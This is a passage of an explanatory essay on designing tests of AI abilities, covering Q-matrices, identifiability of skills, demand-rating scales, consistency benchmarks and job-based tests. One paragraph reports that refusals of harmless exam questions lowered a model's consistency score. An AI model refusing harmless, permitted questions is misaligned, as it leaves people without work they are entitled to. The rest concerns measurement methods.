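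A system could also fail because it misread the commands, so the tester should include some questions with only one command. The tester can then increase the number of commands without changing anything else. A system that makes an error on 1% of commands will complete 12 commands without a mistake 89% of the time, and 48 commands 62% of the time. A system that cannot track will drop to about 20% after only a few commands. With sequences of 400 commands, the two systems would be hard to tell apart, because even the first would finish without a mistake only 2% of the time.

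Testing people helps to find faulty questions and provides a standard of comparison. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 315 groups of questions that they expected people to find easy. Four people answered one question from each group with pen and paper but no calculator or internet, since the models would have no tools either. The researchers removed the 64 groups in which fewer than three of the four answered correctly. An audit then removed another 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys, which left 136.

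### Finding out which operation is missing

The tester can make the ball test harder by showing examples instead of stating the rules. For instance, the examples might show "zup" moving the ball from box 1 to box 3 and from box 4 to box 1. The system now has to infer the rules as well as track the ball, so if it fails, the tester can't tell from the result which operation is missing.

A Q-matrix, a table with a row for each task and a column for each operation, helps the tester choose additional tasks. An entry is 1 if the task requires the operation and 0 if it does not. The Q-matrix below also lists expected scores for four kinds of system. These scores assume that a system with every operation a task requires still fails 10% of the time, and that a system missing any of them guesses correctly 20% of the time.

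| Task | Requires A | Requires B | Score with A and B | Score with A only | Score with B only | Score with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer one rule from examples and apply it once | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Read both rules and follow 12 commands | 0 | 1 | 90% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Infer both rules from examples and follow 12 commands | 1 | 1 | 90% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

On the combined task, three of the four kinds of system score 20%. The other two tasks distinguish those three. For example, a system with A but not B scores 90% on the first and 20% on the second.

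Ten questions on each isolating task would be enough if these rates were right and errors on different questions were independent. Suppose the tester credits a system with the operation if it gets at least six right. A system that only guesses would pass less than 1% of the time, and a system with the operation would fail about 0.2% of the time. If a single misunderstanding could make all ten answers wrong, the tester would need questions in several formats.

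The tester can also use the expected scores to check the Q-matrix. If a system scores 90% on the first task, 60% on the second and 20% on the third, its scores match none of the four patterns. The system may track the ball unreliably, or it may do the second task in a way the tester overlooked.

Testers rarely know the slip and guess rates in advance, so they estimate them from the results of many test-takers. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved which sets of tasks make this possible under the standard model used above. Each operation must be required by at least three tasks, including one that requires no other operation. If testers set aside one such single-operation task for each operation, no two operations may be required by exactly the same remaining tasks. For operations A and B, two tasks that require only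 A, two that require only B and one that requires both would meet these conditions.

Collecting more data does not fix a design that breaks these requirements. Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 people taking a test with one task for A, one for B and eight that required both. Guess rates of 20% on both single-operation tasks fitted the results exactly as well as rates of 32% on one and 5% on the other.

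### When no task isolates an operation

Sometimes a tester has a task that requires operation A and another that requires both A and B, but none that requires B alone. A system that passes the first and fails the second probably lacks B. If it fails both, it probably lacks A, but the tester can't tell whether it has B.

Statistical software may still give an answer about B, based only on its starting assumptions. In a well-known set of results on subtracting fractions, such methods often classified people who got every question wrong as having most of the skills. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2013), in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*, recommend working out which tasks each combination of operations would pass, and grouping the combinations that give the same results. For example, if a third task requires B and C, the eight possible combinations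 of the three operations fall into only five groups. A system with only B, one with only C and one with none of the three would all fail every task, so they belong to the same group. The tester should report the group and not choose among its members.

Where possible, it is better for the tester to do the other operation for the system. If the tester states the rules of the ball test, the system doesn't have to infer them. Similarly, a system normally has to produce some reasoning before it can check its own reasoning, but the tester can supply a finished argument that contains an error and ask the system to find the error.

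*Theorems and Methods of a Complete Q Matrix With Attribute Hierarchies* notes that isolating tasks may be impossible if one operation, A, is a real prerequisite for another, B. But any system that lacks A must then also lack B, so the ambiguity disappears. The tester only needs to compare tasks that require A with tasks that require both.

### Screening tasks for overlap and luck

For tests of AGI, Burnell and colleagues recommend tasks that target specific abilities, stay secret until the test, and vary in structure, format, and difficulty for people. They also want an independent party to audit the tasks and the results.

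Difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines. In Kelly and colleagues' trials, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. The models did worse at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The output format can also make a task harder. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required structured output, such as the data format JSON, which is hard for some models to produce.

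ARC Prize used a more exact check to keep the games in ARC-AGI-3 from resembling one another. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This check catches near-duplicates but allows a good deal of overlap. If each game takes 200 lines to solve separately, the check flags the pair only if a program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both. Two such games whose solutions share 120 lines would pass, because a program for both would need 280.

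The designers also checked that random play would complete a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Their software mapped the situations a player could reach and the actions that led from one to another, then used the map to calculate or bound the chance of winning at random. Suppose a player has four keys and only one sequence of seven presses wins. Random play would succeed once in 4⁷, or 16,384, attempts, so the level would pass. If the winning sequence had only six presses, random play would succeed once in 4,096 attempts, and the level would fail.

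In the ball test's terms, this reduces the guess rate from 20% to at most 0.01%. A single success then rules out luck almost completely, but the player could still have succeeded through a methodical search. ARC Prize discourages this by scoring players on the number of actions they use.

### Labelling the questions in existing benchmarks

Researchers can also add Q-matrices to existing benchmarks. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that experts could not easily label thousands of changing questions by hand. Some researchers therefore have language models do it. In *SkillEval* (2026), Arda, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini list the skills that each of 9,523 questions required. They grouped these into 100 skills and estimated a profile for each of 3,811 language models. Three engineers checked 780 question-skill pairings and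 accepted 83.6% by majority vote.

The profiles changed very little when Arda and colleagues repeated the estimation, with an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. But every run used the same Q-matrix, so any mistakes in it would affect them all. More than a third of the 100 skills also had fewer than ten questions.

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models. When an ability had fewer than ten questions, the estimates often matched the models' accuracy on those questions poorly. Only six of the abilities are kinds of thinking, such as solving problems in several steps. The others are areas of knowledge, such as algebra, and a low score in one of these may show which topic a model does poorly on without showing which operation it lacks.

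### Rating how much a question demands

A Q-matrix records whether a task requires something but not how much of it. ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") replaces the ones and zeros with a scale. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) provides scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, including attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each guide runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

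Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability as the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. To estimate logical reasoning, for example, they use only questions whose other demands are no higher than the demand for logical reasoning. They do this because few questions isolate a single ability.

Models' abilities and questions' demands are measured on the same scales, so testers can compare them directly. A small DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has demands of only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model got 90.5% of the questions right. On OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 or 5, it got 13.3%. Someone who saw only one of these scores might have concluded that the model could reason well, or that it could hardly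 reason.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the 20 benchmarks measured what their designers said they did. A benchmark counted as sensitive if its demand for the intended ability averaged at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1. It counted as specific if its average demand was below 2 for everything else. No benchmark met both criteria. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, mainly measured whether a model could find the relevant information in the text it was given.

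The sensitivity criterion is a little too strict for testing a single operation. A set of questions that all require level 3 of an ability would fail it, however well they isolate that ability, because their levels don't vary. The criterion makes more sense when the aim is to find the highest level at which a model succeeds.

ADeLe's ratings also help predict which questions a language model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model to make these predictions from the ratings. They then measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictions scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model to predict success from the text of the questions, and it did equally well on familiar tasks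 but worse on new ones.

These are good results for predictions about unfamiliar tasks, but the most accurate of the 15 models in the study was OpenAI's o1, which is now far behind the best systems. Few of the questions were at the highest levels, so the battery would need harder ones to measure Astra. The scales measure abilities rather than operations, so a tester who wants to identify an operation still has to rule out other ways of getting the answer.

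### Why consistency matters

A model that answers a question correctly may fail when given the same question again or a slightly different version. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam, published in November 2026, to measure this. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group are meant to require the same ability but differ in details such as names, order or layout. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

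The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. The five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure. Gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

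If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real figure was much higher because errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

Most of the errors do not seem to come from missing operations. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any error had errors on only one of the four questions, whereas a model without the necessary ability should have had trouble with all four. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question and seldom on the other three. That question may contain an extra demand that the audit missed, so a tester should compare it closely with the others before attributing the failures to the models.

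A system can also fail for reasons unrelated to the question. Refusals, which came from safety filters or the models themselves, lowered Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. This choice is reasonable for measuring reliability, but a tester looking for a missing operation should count refusals separately.

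The 86% does not show that the best models are less reliable than people. Individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they tried, but they answered each question only once, so nobody knows how consistently they would answer. The exam leaves out questions that a panel of earlier models always answered correctly, so its error rates are probably higher than those for simple questions in general.

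Requiring consistency helps rule out guessing, but it can hide an operation that works imperfectly. In the ball test, a system that guesses would get four questions in a row right only 0.16% of the time. A system that can track the ball but slips 10% of the time would get all four right 66% of the time, so a tester who required a perfect score would wrongly fail it about a third of the time. The single-try score and the consistency score are therefore more informative together than either alone.

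### Tests made of whole jobs

Some tests of general intelligence use complete jobs instead of isolated operations. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A company could in principle pass it with a separate narrow program for every job, like the Kludge AI that MIRI imagined. Nilsson wanted researchers to build general systems that could learn each job, but the share of jobs done would not by itself distinguish such a system from a collection of narrow programs.

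Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten tasks for a bet about AI's abilities at the end of 2027. They include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them. The list is broad, but most people could not write the code or make the discovery, so a system that fails those tasks could still have the breadth of human competence.

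The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients paid for. Evaluators judge whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

Tests built on long pieces of work measure integration, the ability to combine many operations. A designer, for example, may have to interpret a vague request, keep track of files, notice mistakes and decide when the work is good enough. A system could pass a separate test of each operation and still fail to use the right one at the right time.

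A system's overall score on a set of projects does not show which operation failed, so it cannot show whether the system needs to become more reliable at every operation or gain one it lacks. If every project required ten operations and a system performed each one correctly 91.5% of the time, independently, it would succeed on 41% of the projects. A system that performed nine operations perfectly but lacked the tenth would get the same score if 59% of the projects required the tenth.

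The same arithmetic makes progress hard to interpret. If each project requires ten operations, improving the success rate on each operation from 69% to 91.5% would raise the share of projects completed from 2.5% to 41%. A system could therefore complete sixteen times as many projects without gaining any new operation.

Burnell and colleagues regard tests of whole jobs and tests of specific abilities as complementary. A tester can combine them by starting with a project that a system failed and supplying one intermediate result at a time. If the system succeeds once it has a clear summary of the client's request, it probably had trouble interpreting the request. The tester can then write tasks that isolate that operation and check whether the same weakness appears elsewhere.

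### When a test becomes a training target

But a published test soon becomes a training target, as ARC Prize believes its earlier puzzles did. The score may then rise without any improvement in the operation.

Test designers usually respond by keeping most of the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions, and ARC Prize published only 25 of its games. But to test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send games to the company's servers, where they could leak, so it keeps a separate set of 55 for a competition. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions, which is one reason Burnell and colleagues want an independent audit.

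Hidden questions are not enough if a developer can generate thousands of similar ones, so the tester should also change the form of the task. In the ball test, changing the commands or the number of boxes would not help much, because a developer could train on every variation. The tester could describe a parcel passing between people in an office according to rules about who hands it to whom, which also requires tracking but looks quite different.

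If training a model on balls and boxes also improves its performance on parcels, the model has probably learned to track objects more generally, and the higher score is valid. If only the score on balls and boxes improves, that version of the test no longer measures tracking.

The objection is therefore right about any fixed set of questions, but it does less damage to the procedure for designing them, because testers can keep the same Q-matrix and write new tasks to fit it. This is expensive, since every new form needs its own search for shortcuts and its own trials with people. Each form may also need replacing quickly, as ARC-AGI-3 went from release to a perfect score in less than eight months.
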